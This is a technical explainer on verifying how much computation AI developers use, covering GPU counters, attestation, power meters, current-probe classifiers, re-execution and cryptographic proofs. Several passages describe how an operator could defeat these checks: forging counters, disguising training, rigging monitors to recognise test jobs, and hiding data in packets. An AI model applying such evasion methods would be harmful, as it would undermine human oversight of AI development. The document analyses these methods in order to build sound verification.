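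Suppose a verifier adds up operations only for the periods that the classifier flags. With 43% of periods flagged, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 8.6 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. In practice, a developer would have to explain why supposedly harmless work was flagged nearly half the time. So the classifier seems more useful for choosing where to investigate than for calculating a total.

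Training is hard to hide completely because it takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as using a finished model, and therefore much more energy. A developer can spread out this extra work or mix it with other jobs, but then needs more time or more chips. Rahman and Tajdari expect the extra time or chips to be prohibitive for the largest runs, but they tested at most eight GPUs at once.

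### The operator controls the host

All these results assume the readings are genuine. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that an operator with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Even the H100 has no sealed log that would reveal such changes. Engineers designed the counters to help find faults and improve performance, so they had little reason to protect them from the GPU's owner.

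Power plants have a similar weakness. At Berkshire Power, for example, staff had full access to the monitor they biased. But a plant has only a few monitors, and each has to pass physical tests. A data centre may have tens of thousands of GPUs that all use the same driver, so one altered program could falsify every log. The risk is lower when a developer rents its chips, because the cloud company controls the host and has less reason to hide a customer's training.

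Monfared and colleagues explore a method that doesn't rely on the counters. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle based on a fresh random number and measures how long the correct answer takes. One kind of puzzle requires multiplying large matrices, which keeps the tensor cores busy. Another requires steps that the GPU must do in order, and a third requires fast access to the GPU's own memory. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late.

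Because the puzzles are unpredictable, an operator can't prepare the answers in advance. A prompt answer shows that some GPU had enough free capacity at that moment, and frequent puzzles would leave less room for undeclared work. But the puzzles use computing time and electricity. They also show only how busy a chip is, not what it is doing or how many operations it has performed since the last puzzle. Monfared and colleagues describe the results as indicators, not proof.

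### Secure boot, attestation and confidential computing

Modern chips have security features that could protect the readings. The most basic is secure boot, which checks at startup that the chip runs only firmware carrying the manufacturer's digital signature. This makes it hard for an operator to replace the software closest to the counters, but it does not stop the operator from changing the driver or the monitoring program on the host.

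Attestation lets a verifier check which software a machine loaded. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software at launch and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The verifier compares this fingerprint with that of an approved version. If the approved software includes a monitoring program, the verifier knows that the machine started with a genuine copy. Attestation does not show what the machine did next, so a GPU with a valid report could have spent the following month idle or training a model.

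Confidential computing protects software while it runs. The processor places a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) in encrypted memory that the host cannot read or change. Recent Nvidia GPUs extend this protection to the work they do for the virtual machine. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only after attestation succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). The operator's other software therefore could not read or change a monitoring program inside the virtual machine.

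Cloud companies offer confidential computing to customers who don't want the data centre to see their work. This can hinder compute monitoring, because a developer who trains a model in its own confidential virtual machine hides the work from the cloud company as well as from thieves. A verifier would have to approve all the software in the virtual machine and make sure that the developer's code could not interfere with the monitor.

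In the protected mode, Nvidia also disables detailed profiling and restricts precise timers, because they could leak secrets about the work. Asad and Grunseid could still read power and utilisation, so the simpler methods may still work. But a verifier could not use the profiler to correct an operation count for padding.

The mode also slows chips somewhat. Yin and Wang found in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) that a single Nvidia B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. But training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower in Asad and Grunseid's tests, because the GPUs had to encrypt the data they exchanged. If that held for a cluster of 20,000 chips, the developer would lose the work of at least 2,000 of them. Both pairs of authors work for confidential computing companies, which have little reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

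It is unclear whether this protection can cover a whole training cluster. On the H100, it did not cover the direct links between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links within a server, and Yin and Wang describe protected groups of up to eight Blackwell GPUs. The largest training runs use thousands of servers, but neither Yin and Wang nor Asad and Grunseid tested the links between servers.

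Even within one server, attestation is incomplete. The GPUs exchange data through switches, and the data centre's software controls which routes the data can take. Yin and Wang found that a customer can verify the virtual machine and the GPUs, but not that software or the routes. A verifier relying on the same evidence could not prove where all the data went.

The operator also has physical access to the chips. Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia's design explicitly does not cover advanced physical attacks, and that other researchers have broken confidential computing in practice at low cost. Outsiders have trouble judging how secure the design is. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, reports that most of its components are closed and that Nvidia leaves many technical details undefined.

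### What a certified counter would have to guarantee

Europe's type approval for stack monitors could be an efficient model for compute counters, since one set of tests would cover every chip of the same design. The table lists what such an approval might require.

| Stack monitoring | Equivalent for a compute counter | Current GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor measures a defined quantity | A running total of operations for each number format | They report activity and clock speed, and the verifier has to work out the total |
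| Tests establish the size of the error | Independent tests with many matrix sizes, formats and real training jobs | Nvidia has tested its own method |
| The owner must account for every operating hour | A total that nobody can reset, with a record of any gaps | An operator who controls the host can reset or suppress counters |
| The record comes from an identified monitor | Each reading carries the chip's signature and a fresh number from the verifier, so nobody can reuse an old one | Chips can sign a report on their software, but their ordinary readings are unsigned |
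| Significant changes require new tests | New firmware or monitoring software needs approval | Attestation can show which version a machine loaded |

Rahman and Tajdari say their classifier would need counters that the operator cannot alter, signed readings, and attested monitoring software. These protections would make the readings authentic, but an authentic reading can still be inaccurate, so a certified counter would need to pass tests of both authenticity and accuracy. Approval of a stack analyser puts more weight on accuracy, because daily and yearly tests at the plant can catch many problems that arise later.

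*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three designs that could provide this protection. The cheapest adapts the counters that GPUs already have, but it is the weakest against a dishonest operator. A second design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, where it monitors all the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but it depends entirely on that processor, and nobody has published figures on how much it would slow the chip down.

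The third design scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each tracks a usage allowance and can block the chip's work when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or half a percent of an H100's total. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of the circuits, but they would have no protective case.

Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development, and cites an estimate that the mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. For domestic regulation, Ansari suggests using the existing counters in the meantime, where cloud companies are willing to cooperate.

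Trust in the counter would also depend on who makes it. Nvidia gains nothing when a customer's reading is too low, much as the maker of a stack analyser has no stake in a power plant's allowances. Google, however, designs the chips on which it trains its own models, so it would be making the counter that measures its own compute. An outside laboratory would therefore need to examine the design as well as test the finished chip.

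## Can a power meter outside the chip measure computation?

An external power meter is the closest counterpart to the probe in a smokestack. The verifier can own it, attach it to a cable that feeds the AI chips, and read it without relying on software the operator controls. But it measures electricity, and the energy a chip uses per operation varies widely, so even a perfect power meter can set only a loose limit on how much computation took place.

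### Where the meter would go

A meter can cover one chip, a server, a rack of servers or a whole data centre. Baker and colleagues note that a few ordinary electricity meters may be enough for a data centre, but their readings would include the power used by cooling, host computers and the network, which a verifier would have to estimate and subtract. Meters on individual chips would avoid this problem, but fitting them may require a new server design, and covering every data-centre chip would take millions of meters.

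If the verifier owned the power meter, it would have less reason to fear tampering than EPA does with monitors that belong to the plants. But the operator might worry that the verifier was using the meter to spy on it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design and that the operator inspect a random sample of the meters. Inspectors would read the logs on site under supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. They would also have to look for unmetered cables and generators, and could compare the readings with the heat the building gives off.

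### From watts to operations

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a chip's power draw as

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

The overhead is the electricity that doesn't depend on the number of operations, such as leakage current and cooling. Operations are those the hardware performs, including repeated ones.

Energy per operation is usually given in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A trillion operations per second at one picojoule each use one watt. Suppose a chip uses 1.5 picojoules per operation and has an overhead of 80 watts. At 100 trillion operations per second, it draws 150 + 80 = 230 watts. If each operation used only 0.75 picojoules, the chip could do 200 trillion per second and the meter would still read 230 watts.

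A power plant measures pollutant concentration and gas flow with separate instruments, then multiplies them to calculate the tonnage it emits. A power meter measures only total power, which is the rate of computation multiplied by the energy per operation, plus overhead. The verifier has to work backwards from that total to the rate of computation.

### Why the energy per operation changes

A chip calculates by switching transistors on and off, and each switch takes a little energy. The energy per operation depends on how much circuitry the operation involves, what share of it switches, and the square of the supply voltage. A faster clock raises this energy only indirectly, because it usually needs a higher voltage.

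Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects on an Nvidia A100, using matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. The table gives the ratio between the settings that used the most and least energy, with the other conditions held constant.

| What changes | Ratio in energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 |
| Data values | 1.88 |
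| Supply voltage | About 1.5 (estimated) |
| Location of the data | 1.04 |

The researchers couldn't control the chip's clock, so they estimated the effect of voltage. If the voltage can vary by 10% either way, the ratio is (1.1/0.9)², or about 1.5. The location of the data mattered little because these multiplications reuse the same numbers many times. Location would probably matter more for work that constantly fetches new data from memory.

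Number format has the largest effect because multiplying longer numbers takes larger circuits. Even the same multiplication can take different amounts of energy, depending on how the chip performs it. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) compared two ways of multiplying 32-bit matrices on a GB200, a newer Nvidia chip. For large matrices, emulating the calculation with 16-bit arithmetic was about 40% more energy-efficient than using the chip's 32-bit circuits. The emulation drew more power but took less than half the time.

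Data values affect a chip's power draw because a circuit uses little energy while its inputs stay the same. Hardly any bits change when a chip multiplies only zeros, but about half of the input bits flip at each step when the numbers are random. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) proposes the same explanation for the extra power that 64-bit multiplications draw when the data are random. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a test in which an A100 drew 67% more power with random values than with fixed ones, although it worked about 4% more slowly. A verifier who took higher power to mean more computation would have wrongly concluded that the A100 computed faster with random values.

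Overhead can also distort estimates of computation from power, especially when the meter covers a whole server. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, trained the same image classifier twice on a server with eight H100s. Both runs went through the same images 200 times, so they needed about the same arithmetic. The only difference was the batch size, the number of images the model processes before each update.

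| Batch size | Duration | Median power | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 images | 26.75 hours | 4.68 kW | 123 kWh |
| 4,096 images | 5.25 hours | 6.26 kW | 30 kWh |

The slower run used four times as much energy, partly because the server drew 1.86 kilowatts even when idle. Over the slower run, this idle power added up to about 50 kilowatt-hours, more than the faster run used in total. But with idle power subtracted from both runs, the slower one still used about 3.6 times as much energy, so a verifier could not correct the error just by measuring an idle server.

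### How much undeclared work could fit

Kimpson and colleagues consider a verifier that has an operator's declaration of what its chips did and a trustworthy record of the power they drew. They ask how much additional computation the chips could have done without making the total energy suspiciously high. Their measure, β, is the largest amount of undeclared computation that the verifier cannot rule out from the power record, as a share of what the machine could have done in the declared number format over the same period.

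For example, suppose a machine can do 100 operations in some period and its operator declares 50. Each declared operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, depending on conditions the verifier can't observe. An honest operator might therefore have used anything from 40 to 60 units, so the verifier has to accept any total up to 60. If the declared work used only 40, the other 20 could have powered 25 undeclared operations at 0.8 units each. The machine had time for 50 more operations, so it could have run all 25, and β is 25/100, or 0.25.

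The general calculation uses the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + overhead slack

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up. The highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation are r_high and r_low, and r_hidden is the lowest possible cost of an undeclared one. The overhead slack is the uncertainty in the overhead energy, divided by r_hidden and by the machine's capacity. The factor γ shows how much faster the machine could run in the format of the undeclared work than in the declared format. With no overhead slack and γ = 1, the example gives

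energy limit = 0.5 × (1.2 − 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.25

capacity limit = (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5.

As the operator declares more work, the energy limit rises because there is more energy whose exact use is uncertain, and the capacity limit falls because less of the machine is free. In the example, the two limits meet when the declared work takes up two-thirds of the capacity, and β reaches its maximum of one-third. When the machine is fully occupied, β is zero. Kimpson and colleagues use the maximum as their main figure because the operator decides how much work to run and declare.

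### What the A100 measurements showed

On the A100, an operation in the declared 16-bit format cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The cheapest undeclared operation, in an 8-bit format, cost 0.51. The overhead could lie anywhere in a range about 41 watts wide, which adds 0.26 to the energy limit. The A100's published top speed is twice as high for 8-bit operations as for 16-bit ones, so γ is 2. The two limits meet when the declared work takes up 42% of the machine:

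energy limit = 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16

capacity limit = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16.

The worst-case β is therefore 1.16. It can exceed 1 because it is measured relative to the machine's capacity in the slower, declared format. In the worst case, the verifier could not rule out that the machine was performing almost 2.8 undeclared operations for every declared one.

This figure is deliberately pessimistic because it combines the least favourable value of every uncertain quantity, and there may be no real job that can reach all of them at once. The 0.51 picojoules also come from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. Using the speeds the researchers achieved instead of the published ones lowers the result to 0.91.

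To find out how much of the gap was real, they compared pairs of ten-second runs with the same declared work. One run in each pair also included undeclared work, but its total energy stayed within what an honest operator might have used. The most undeclared work that passed this test was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, about twice the declared work. The true maximum for this A100 setup is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Either would be a very large error for a stack monitor.

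### What it would take to narrow the limit

Additional information reduces β. The restrictions in the table are cumulative, so each row also relies on the ones above it.

| Restriction | What it demands of the operator | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier confirms the number format of the declared work | Declare the format and allow a check | 1.16 |
| The verifier observes the clock speed and where the data are | Lock the clocks or let the verifier monitor them, and show how the job uses memory | Not calculated |
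| The verifier reruns the declared work and measures its energy use | Supply the code and data | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much energy as typical language-model calculations | Nothing, because this is an assumption | 0.071 |
| The overhead is that of a chip already in use | Keep the chip active throughout the period | 0.059 |

A verifier who reran the work would learn how much energy the operator's own data and code require, which would remove most of the uncertainty about declared operations. But the result applies only at the same clock speed and voltage. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed of the operator's chips, β stays at about 1 even after the rerun. Kimpson and colleagues mention three possible solutions: signed clock readings from the chip, a rule that fixes the clock speed, and an antenna beside the rack that picks up the clock's radio emissions. None is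 ready for use, so a verifier could not achieve the lower figures today.

The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's hardware uses within 0.05 picojoules of the energy per operation that the operator's uses. Results from three other A100s were within 2% to 3% of those from the first, which supports the assumption for chips of the same model. A gap of 0.2 picojoules, which the researchers use to represent chips from different manufacturers, would raise β to about 0.54.

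The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on what the undeclared work is. The researchers ran part of a real language model on ordinary text, in an 8-bit format, and found that each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. That is about five times the energy needed to multiply zeros, so the same unexplained energy could power only about a fifth as many operations. The figure is a reasonable guide to useful AI work, but they tested only two versions of one model component. They present the result as a case study and don't claim that all useful computation uses this much energy.

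About 70% of the final β of 0.059 comes from uncertainty about the overhead. A trusted sensor that measured the overhead directly could reduce β to 0.030. Still, if the same β of 0.059 applied to the 20,000 chips in the earlier example, it would amount to about 9 × 10^24 FLOP over 90 days, just below the EU threshold.

### What the limit takes for granted

All these values of β assume that the operator cannot falsify the meter's readings and that the declared work really ran. Tamper-evident casings and inspections could make the first assumption fairly safe, but a power meter cannot confirm the second. If an operator declared a job and never ran it, the energy set aside for that job could have powered something else, and the limit would no longer hold. The verifier would need separate evidence that the job ran, such as results it can reproduce by re-running it.

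Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the A100's built-in counter, which was acceptable in a laboratory where nobody had a reason to tamper with it. A meter on the power cable would also measure losses in the power supply and possibly the cooling, which would widen the range of possible overheads. The researchers haven't extended the calculation to a data centre, where the operator can divide declared work among thousands of chips in many ways.

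Newer chips may loosen the capacity limit. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured four times as many operations per second in a 4-bit format as in a 16-bit one on Nvidia's B200. If γ were 4 and every other value stayed the same, the worst-case β would rise from 1.16 to about 1.56. Energy use would differ too, so somebody would have to repeat the measurements on each new chip design.

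### Recognising training from the current

A chip's current rises and falls many times a second as the chip moves between different kinds of work. This pattern can show what sort of job is running, but a measurement of total energy doesn't capture it.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip. A classifier then separated training, use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari achieved similar accuracy with the chip's own telemetry, but the probe's readings don't pass through the operator's software.

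Training stands out from the use of a finished model mainly because only training includes the optimiser update, the step in which the chip changes the model's parameters. The current briefly dips during this step because the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, whereas it does a lot of arithmetic during the rest of training.

The probe took about ten million samples a second, but almost all the useful information was at frequencies below 20,000 cycles per second. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy was still about 95%. A practical device could therefore be much simpler than their laboratory equipment.

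They also made 680 recordings in which they disguised training in four ways. For three of the disguises, the classifier caught at least 99% of the training, although its own training data contained no examples of the disguise being tested. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the test. Adding a rule that detects the dip in current raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% on the models for which the paper gives figures.

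The classifier was less reliable on another researcher's recordings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested two versions on a much smaller language model running on an H200. The version built using examples of disguised training detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with ordinary use, but it labelled every recording of the model processing users' prompts as training. The other version wrongly flagged only 2.4% of these recordings but completely missed one of the three training runs. Processing a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, as training does, which may explain the false alarms. Kimpson got better results by comparing the current with recordings of the declared work, a method closer to a reference test.

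A data centre would have too many chips to fit each with a laboratory probe, so a meter on the main supply would be more practical. Such a meter might detect the rhythm of large training runs, in which the chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again, typically about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this signal and found that a tracking program could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1% of the time. The meter would have to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. In Latif and colleagues' experiment, the rack equipment recorded power once a minute, which is often enough to measure total energy but far too slow to detect this rhythm.

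The program still detected 87% of simulated training runs within a day when they used the most effective disguise tested. In a small real experiment, that disguise required 93% more computation to train an equally good model. But the program detects a rhythm in power use, which other regular work or a chip's own power management can also produce. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre.

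### Why a stack analyser has an easier task

A power meter outside the chip measures energy use, which is an unreliable guide to the amount of computation. A test job can show how much energy that job uses, but another job with the same number of operations may use twice as much. A smokestack analyser doesn't have this problem because it responds to sulphur dioxide itself. A molecule of sulphur dioxide is the same whatever coal it came from, so a cylinder of calibration gas can show whether the analyser reads correctly for any coal.

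A power meter is more like the fuel meter on an oil- or gas-fired unit. To calculate computation from metered energy, a verifier would need to know the energy used per operation, just as calculating sulphur emissions from metered fuel requires the fuel's sulphur content. The plant can analyse a fuel sample to find the sulphur content, but energy per operation can change from one job to the next, and a verifier with only a power meter has no equivalent sample to analyse.

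A more accurate meter would not solve this problem. Kimpson and colleagues assumed a perfect meter when they calculated β, so all the uncertainty comes from the chip. The tests in Part 75, by contrast, mostly check for instrument errors.

A regulator could instead resolve the doubt against the operator, as EPA does when data are missing. If an A100 draws 250 watts while doing 16-bit work, it performs about 114 trillion operations per second at the highest measured energy per operation and 227 trillion at the lowest. A regulator that always assumed the lowest could attribute to an honest operator twice the computation it had done. Power plants can tolerate punitive values because their data are rarely missing, but an AI operator would face such values every hour.

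Counting the hours that chips are in use would be easier. Latif and colleagues' server drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle, but its median draw during training was at least 4.68 kilowatts, so even a simple meter could detect the difference. Multiplying the hours of use by the chips' top speed gives an upper limit on the computation, provided the verifier knows which number formats the chips could have used. This limit would usually be far too high. For the average training job in Nvidia's study, which ran at a quarter of top speed, it would have been about four times the real figure.

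## What could serve as an independent reference test for a compute monitor?

Power plants test a stack monitor with calibration gas and by having a crew take separate measurements with the reference method. A compute monitor would need equivalents of both tests. A job with a known number of operations could replace the gas. Replacing the crew's measurements is harder, because the verifier needs a second way to find out what the operator's chips did during ordinary work.

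### Jobs of known size

A reference workload is a job whose operation count the verifier knows in advance. The verifier could write a program that trains a small model on a fixed number of tokens and calculate the program's operation count from the sizes of the matrices. The verifier could then run the program on the operator's chips and compare the calculated count with the monitor's reading.

The verifier must also confirm that the chips did the work, because a rigged monitor could report the expected number for a job that never ran. For matrix multiplication, the verifier can do this without repeating the whole calculation. Suppose a chip returns a matrix C as the product of A and B. The verifier picks a random list of numbers, r, and calculates A × (B × r) and C × r. The two results agree, apart from rounding, if C is right and almost certainly differ if it is wrong. For 4,096 × 4,096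 matrices, the multiplication takes about 137 billion FLOP and the check about 100 million, or roughly 1,400 times less.

A stack monitor's linearity check needs only three gases, but a compute monitor can go wrong in more ways. Its error may depend on the number format, the sizes of the matrices, the values in them and how heavily the chip is loaded, so the reference workloads would have to vary all of these. Some should also run on thousands of chips at once, as real training does.

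Nine test jobs of 21 minutes each, the minimum length of a RATA run for gas, would take about three hours, or 0.15% of a 90-day training run. The operator would also lose some time saving and restarting its own work. This candidate is the closest to ready. Nvidia's researchers did much the same when they tried their formula on 500 random multiplications in each format. But no regulator or standards body appears to have settled on a set of jobs.

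### A worked accuracy test

Suppose a verifier runs nine reference workloads that average 100 units of computation. The monitor's readings average 91, and the standard deviation of the nine differences, S, is 12. By EPA's formulas,

cc = 2.306 × 12 / √9 = 9.2

relative accuracy = (9 + 9.2) / 100 = 18.2%.

The monitor fails a 10% limit. Yet it does not trigger the bias test, because its average shortfall of 9 is less than the confidence coefficient of 9.2.

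At a power plant this would do no harm, since the readings of a monitor that fails its RATA don't count. But a compute regulator might choose a looser limit, such as 20%, given that the European Commission already accepts errors of 30%. The monitor would then stay in service, reading 9% low, uncorrected. A run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would be recorded as 9.6 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold.

More jobs would make the bias test more sensitive. With 25 jobs and the same average and scatter, the confidence coefficient falls to about 5. The monitor then fails the bias test, and the operator has to multiply later readings by 1 + 9/91, or 1.099. Repeating a computer job is easier than sending a crew up a stack again, so a compute regulator could reasonably ask for many more than nine jobs.

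The scatter could also come from the jobs themselves, whereas at a stack it is largely chance because all nine runs measure much the same gas. The monitor might read 16-bit work correctly and 8-bit work 25% low, and an operator who knew this could do all its training in the 8-bit format. An average over the nine jobs would hide this error, so a regulator should also limit the error for each type of job.

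### Why software can pass a test and still misreport

A dishonest plant can tamper with its analyser, but it cannot make sulphur dioxide behave differently during a test.

In a data centre, the work that the monitor measures is software too, and the operator writes most of it. The operator could rig the monitor to read accurately only when it detects a reference workload, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only in the laboratory. The reference workload would be easy to detect from its matrix sizes or arrival time. The operator could also leave the monitor alone and write its own training code in a form that the monitor undercounts. No reference workload would reveal this, because the verifier would not know to include that form.

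Unannounced tests would make the first kind of cheating riskier. Suppose a rigged monitor reads low on one day in ten. An operator who knows the test dates can make it read accurately on those days. Twenty tests on random days would have an 88% chance of including at least one day when it reads low. But surprise dates don't help if the monitor can recognise the test job within a second.

The verifier could avoid both problems by choosing the test after the work is finished. The operator first records everything its chips do, and the verifier then picks some of the jobs and checks them. Software can't behave differently for a test that nobody has chosen yet, and the test consists of the operator's own code.

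### Running part of the job again

Training is a series of steps, each of which uses one batch of text to update the model's parameters. If the operator has kept the batch, the settings and the parameters from before the update, a verifier can repeat the step on trusted hardware and check whether the new parameters match. The verifier can also count the operations directly. This re-execution is the closest equivalent to the reference method because it measures the operator's real work.

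The verifier needs to repeat only a sample of the training steps. If 1% of the steps in the operator's record are false, 300 steps chosen at random have a 95% chance of including at least one false step. If the 90-day run on 20,000 chips had a million steps, a verifier with 160 similar chips would need about 16 minutes to repeat each step, or three and a half days for all 300.

Storage makes this harder because the values needed to resume training a model with 400 billion parameters take up several terabytes, and no operator would save them a million times. If an operator saved a thousand copies, the verifier would have to repeat whole stretches of 1,000 steps, each of which would take the 160 chips 11 days.

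Random samples are also better at catching invented work than missing work, and a developer who wants to stay below a threshold would leave work out. It could train for two million steps, declare the first 999,999 accurately, and then add one false step that jumps to the finished model. A random sample of 300 of the declared steps would have a 0.03% chance of including the false one. The verifier should therefore also check any point where the parameters changed unusually fast. If the developer spread the jump over many steps, random sampling would work again unless each false change was small enough to pass for a rounding difference.

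Rounding differences are common because chips don't always add numbers in the same order. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away. Adding the fours first gives 1,010. A verifier therefore has to accept results that differ slightly, which gives a dishonest operator some room to cheat.

Special software can force the chips to add in a fixed order, but it is slow. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper mainly about verifying the answers of secret models, reports that a re-execution system called Verde slows 32-bit inference (running a finished model) on one GPU by 58% to 98%. Verde has several parties run the same job, and it works only if at least one of them is honest.

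Even a perfect match on re-execution confirms only the steps that the operator declared. The chips could have run a separate, undeclared job when they were otherwise idle. Re-execution also requires the operator to hand over its code, data and parameters, so the verifier would need a facility that the operator trusts not to leak them.

### Recording the traffic

A sample chosen afterwards is useful only if the operator can't rewrite its records after learning which part the verifier wants. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes locking the record in advance with a device that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of everything that passes. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash, and in practice nobody can find different data that produce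 the same one.

The verifier receives only timestamped hashes of the traffic. It can later ask for any piece of that traffic, and the operator has to produce data that match the hash. A separate facility then reruns the declared work and compares the results, without showing the data to the verifier.

The two sides don't have to trust the same processor. The hashes travel along an optical fibre, and a passive splitter sends part of the light to the operator, who can confirm that the verifier is receiving nothing else. An operator could try to hide messages in the spare fields of data packets or in their timing, so the device overwrites those fields and forwards the packets at times the device sets. When a field needs a random number, each side commits to a number before either reveals theirs, so neither can choose the result.

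Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months with comparatively cheap parts. The operator also has to store the traffic for as long as it wants to prove its compliance. Chatbots commonly send each token of an answer in about 200 bytes of packaging, so a data centre that sent a million tokens a second would have to keep about 17 terabytes of outgoing traffic a day. That is modest for a site with 100,000 chips, the scale the design is meant for.

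The design does not count operations. An operator could still secretly train a model inside the building, but the taps are meant to stop it from getting the results out unnoticed. They would fail if someone carried out a disk, so Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody also monitors the building. They leave the re-execution to others. Taps on the cables between the chips would be more useful for checking a compute meter, because they could capture some of the numbers used in the computation. Cankaya and colleagues plan to cover those taps in later work.

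### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof would let a verifier check a calculation without repeating it or seeing the data. The proof is a file that a computer can, in practice, produce only if it has the correct result of a specified calculation. Producing the proof takes far more work than the calculation itself, but checking it is quick.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system of this kind, in November. It covers inference, not training. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's parameters, and each answer comes with a proof that those parameters produced it. The proof reveals nothing about the parameters, which AI companies usually want to keep secret.

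Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. A single H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The provider needs 39 minutes to prepare each model, and one preparation covers roughly 16 million requests.

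The main drawback is GPU time. Proving an answer took about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Still, at FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 tokens from this model would take about nine seconds. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

The team proved the system's main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. But the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

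Secrecy is an important part of the design. *Sable* (2026) describes another system for proving inference, meant for models whose parameters are already public. If a company used it for a secret model, about 20,000 proofs would reveal the parameters.

A proof of inference is weak evidence of how much computation was done. *FlashProve-Next* cites a finding that an operator can fill a large model with zeros or simple patterns, which then needs much less arithmetic than its size suggests. The operator could declare a lot of inference, prove every answer, and use the chips' spare time for hidden training. The verifier would also have to check that the model in the proofs was the one customers wanted, perhaps by testing how well it performs.

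Nobody appears to have produced a cryptographic proof of a large training run. If the overhead were the same as for inference, proving every step of the 90-day run would take about 1.4 million chips for another 90 days. Proving one step in a thousand, chosen afterwards, would add only about 7% to the compute used. The overhead could be higher, since a training step also includes the backward pass and the parameter update. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, consider the overhead of existing proof systems prohibitive even for inference and propose a kind that needs less computation.

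Proofs of inference may still spread sooner than compute meters, because AI companies have their own reasons to want them. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, it is feasible with current methods, and commercially useful, to prove which version of a model is running. For example, a company could use such proofs to detect tampering by an intruder.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

In November 2026, Kimpson tested a cheaper check, which compares the current flowing into a chip with earlier recordings of the work the operator has declared. The check doesn't count operations, but it could help show that the declared work really ran, which the calculation of β assumes.

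Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, ran a small language model, trained it, or did non-AI work. A program then learned the pattern of declared work from recordings of three activities (processing prompts, generating answers and idling), with no examples of training. It scored each five-second stretch of current by how much it differed from the declared work, and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive, overlapping stretches scored above a threshold.

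On the test day, the chip switched between inference and hidden training. The program detected all 188 training episodes, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was three seconds. In separate recordings, the program flagged at least 99.9% of the training that Kimpson had disguised in four other ways, including training that shared the chip with inference.

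The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. It generated answers for only 29 minutes. There were no false alarms in those 29 minutes, but so short a test is consistent with a true rate of up to about six an hour. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 20,000 chips would have about 2,300 an hour.

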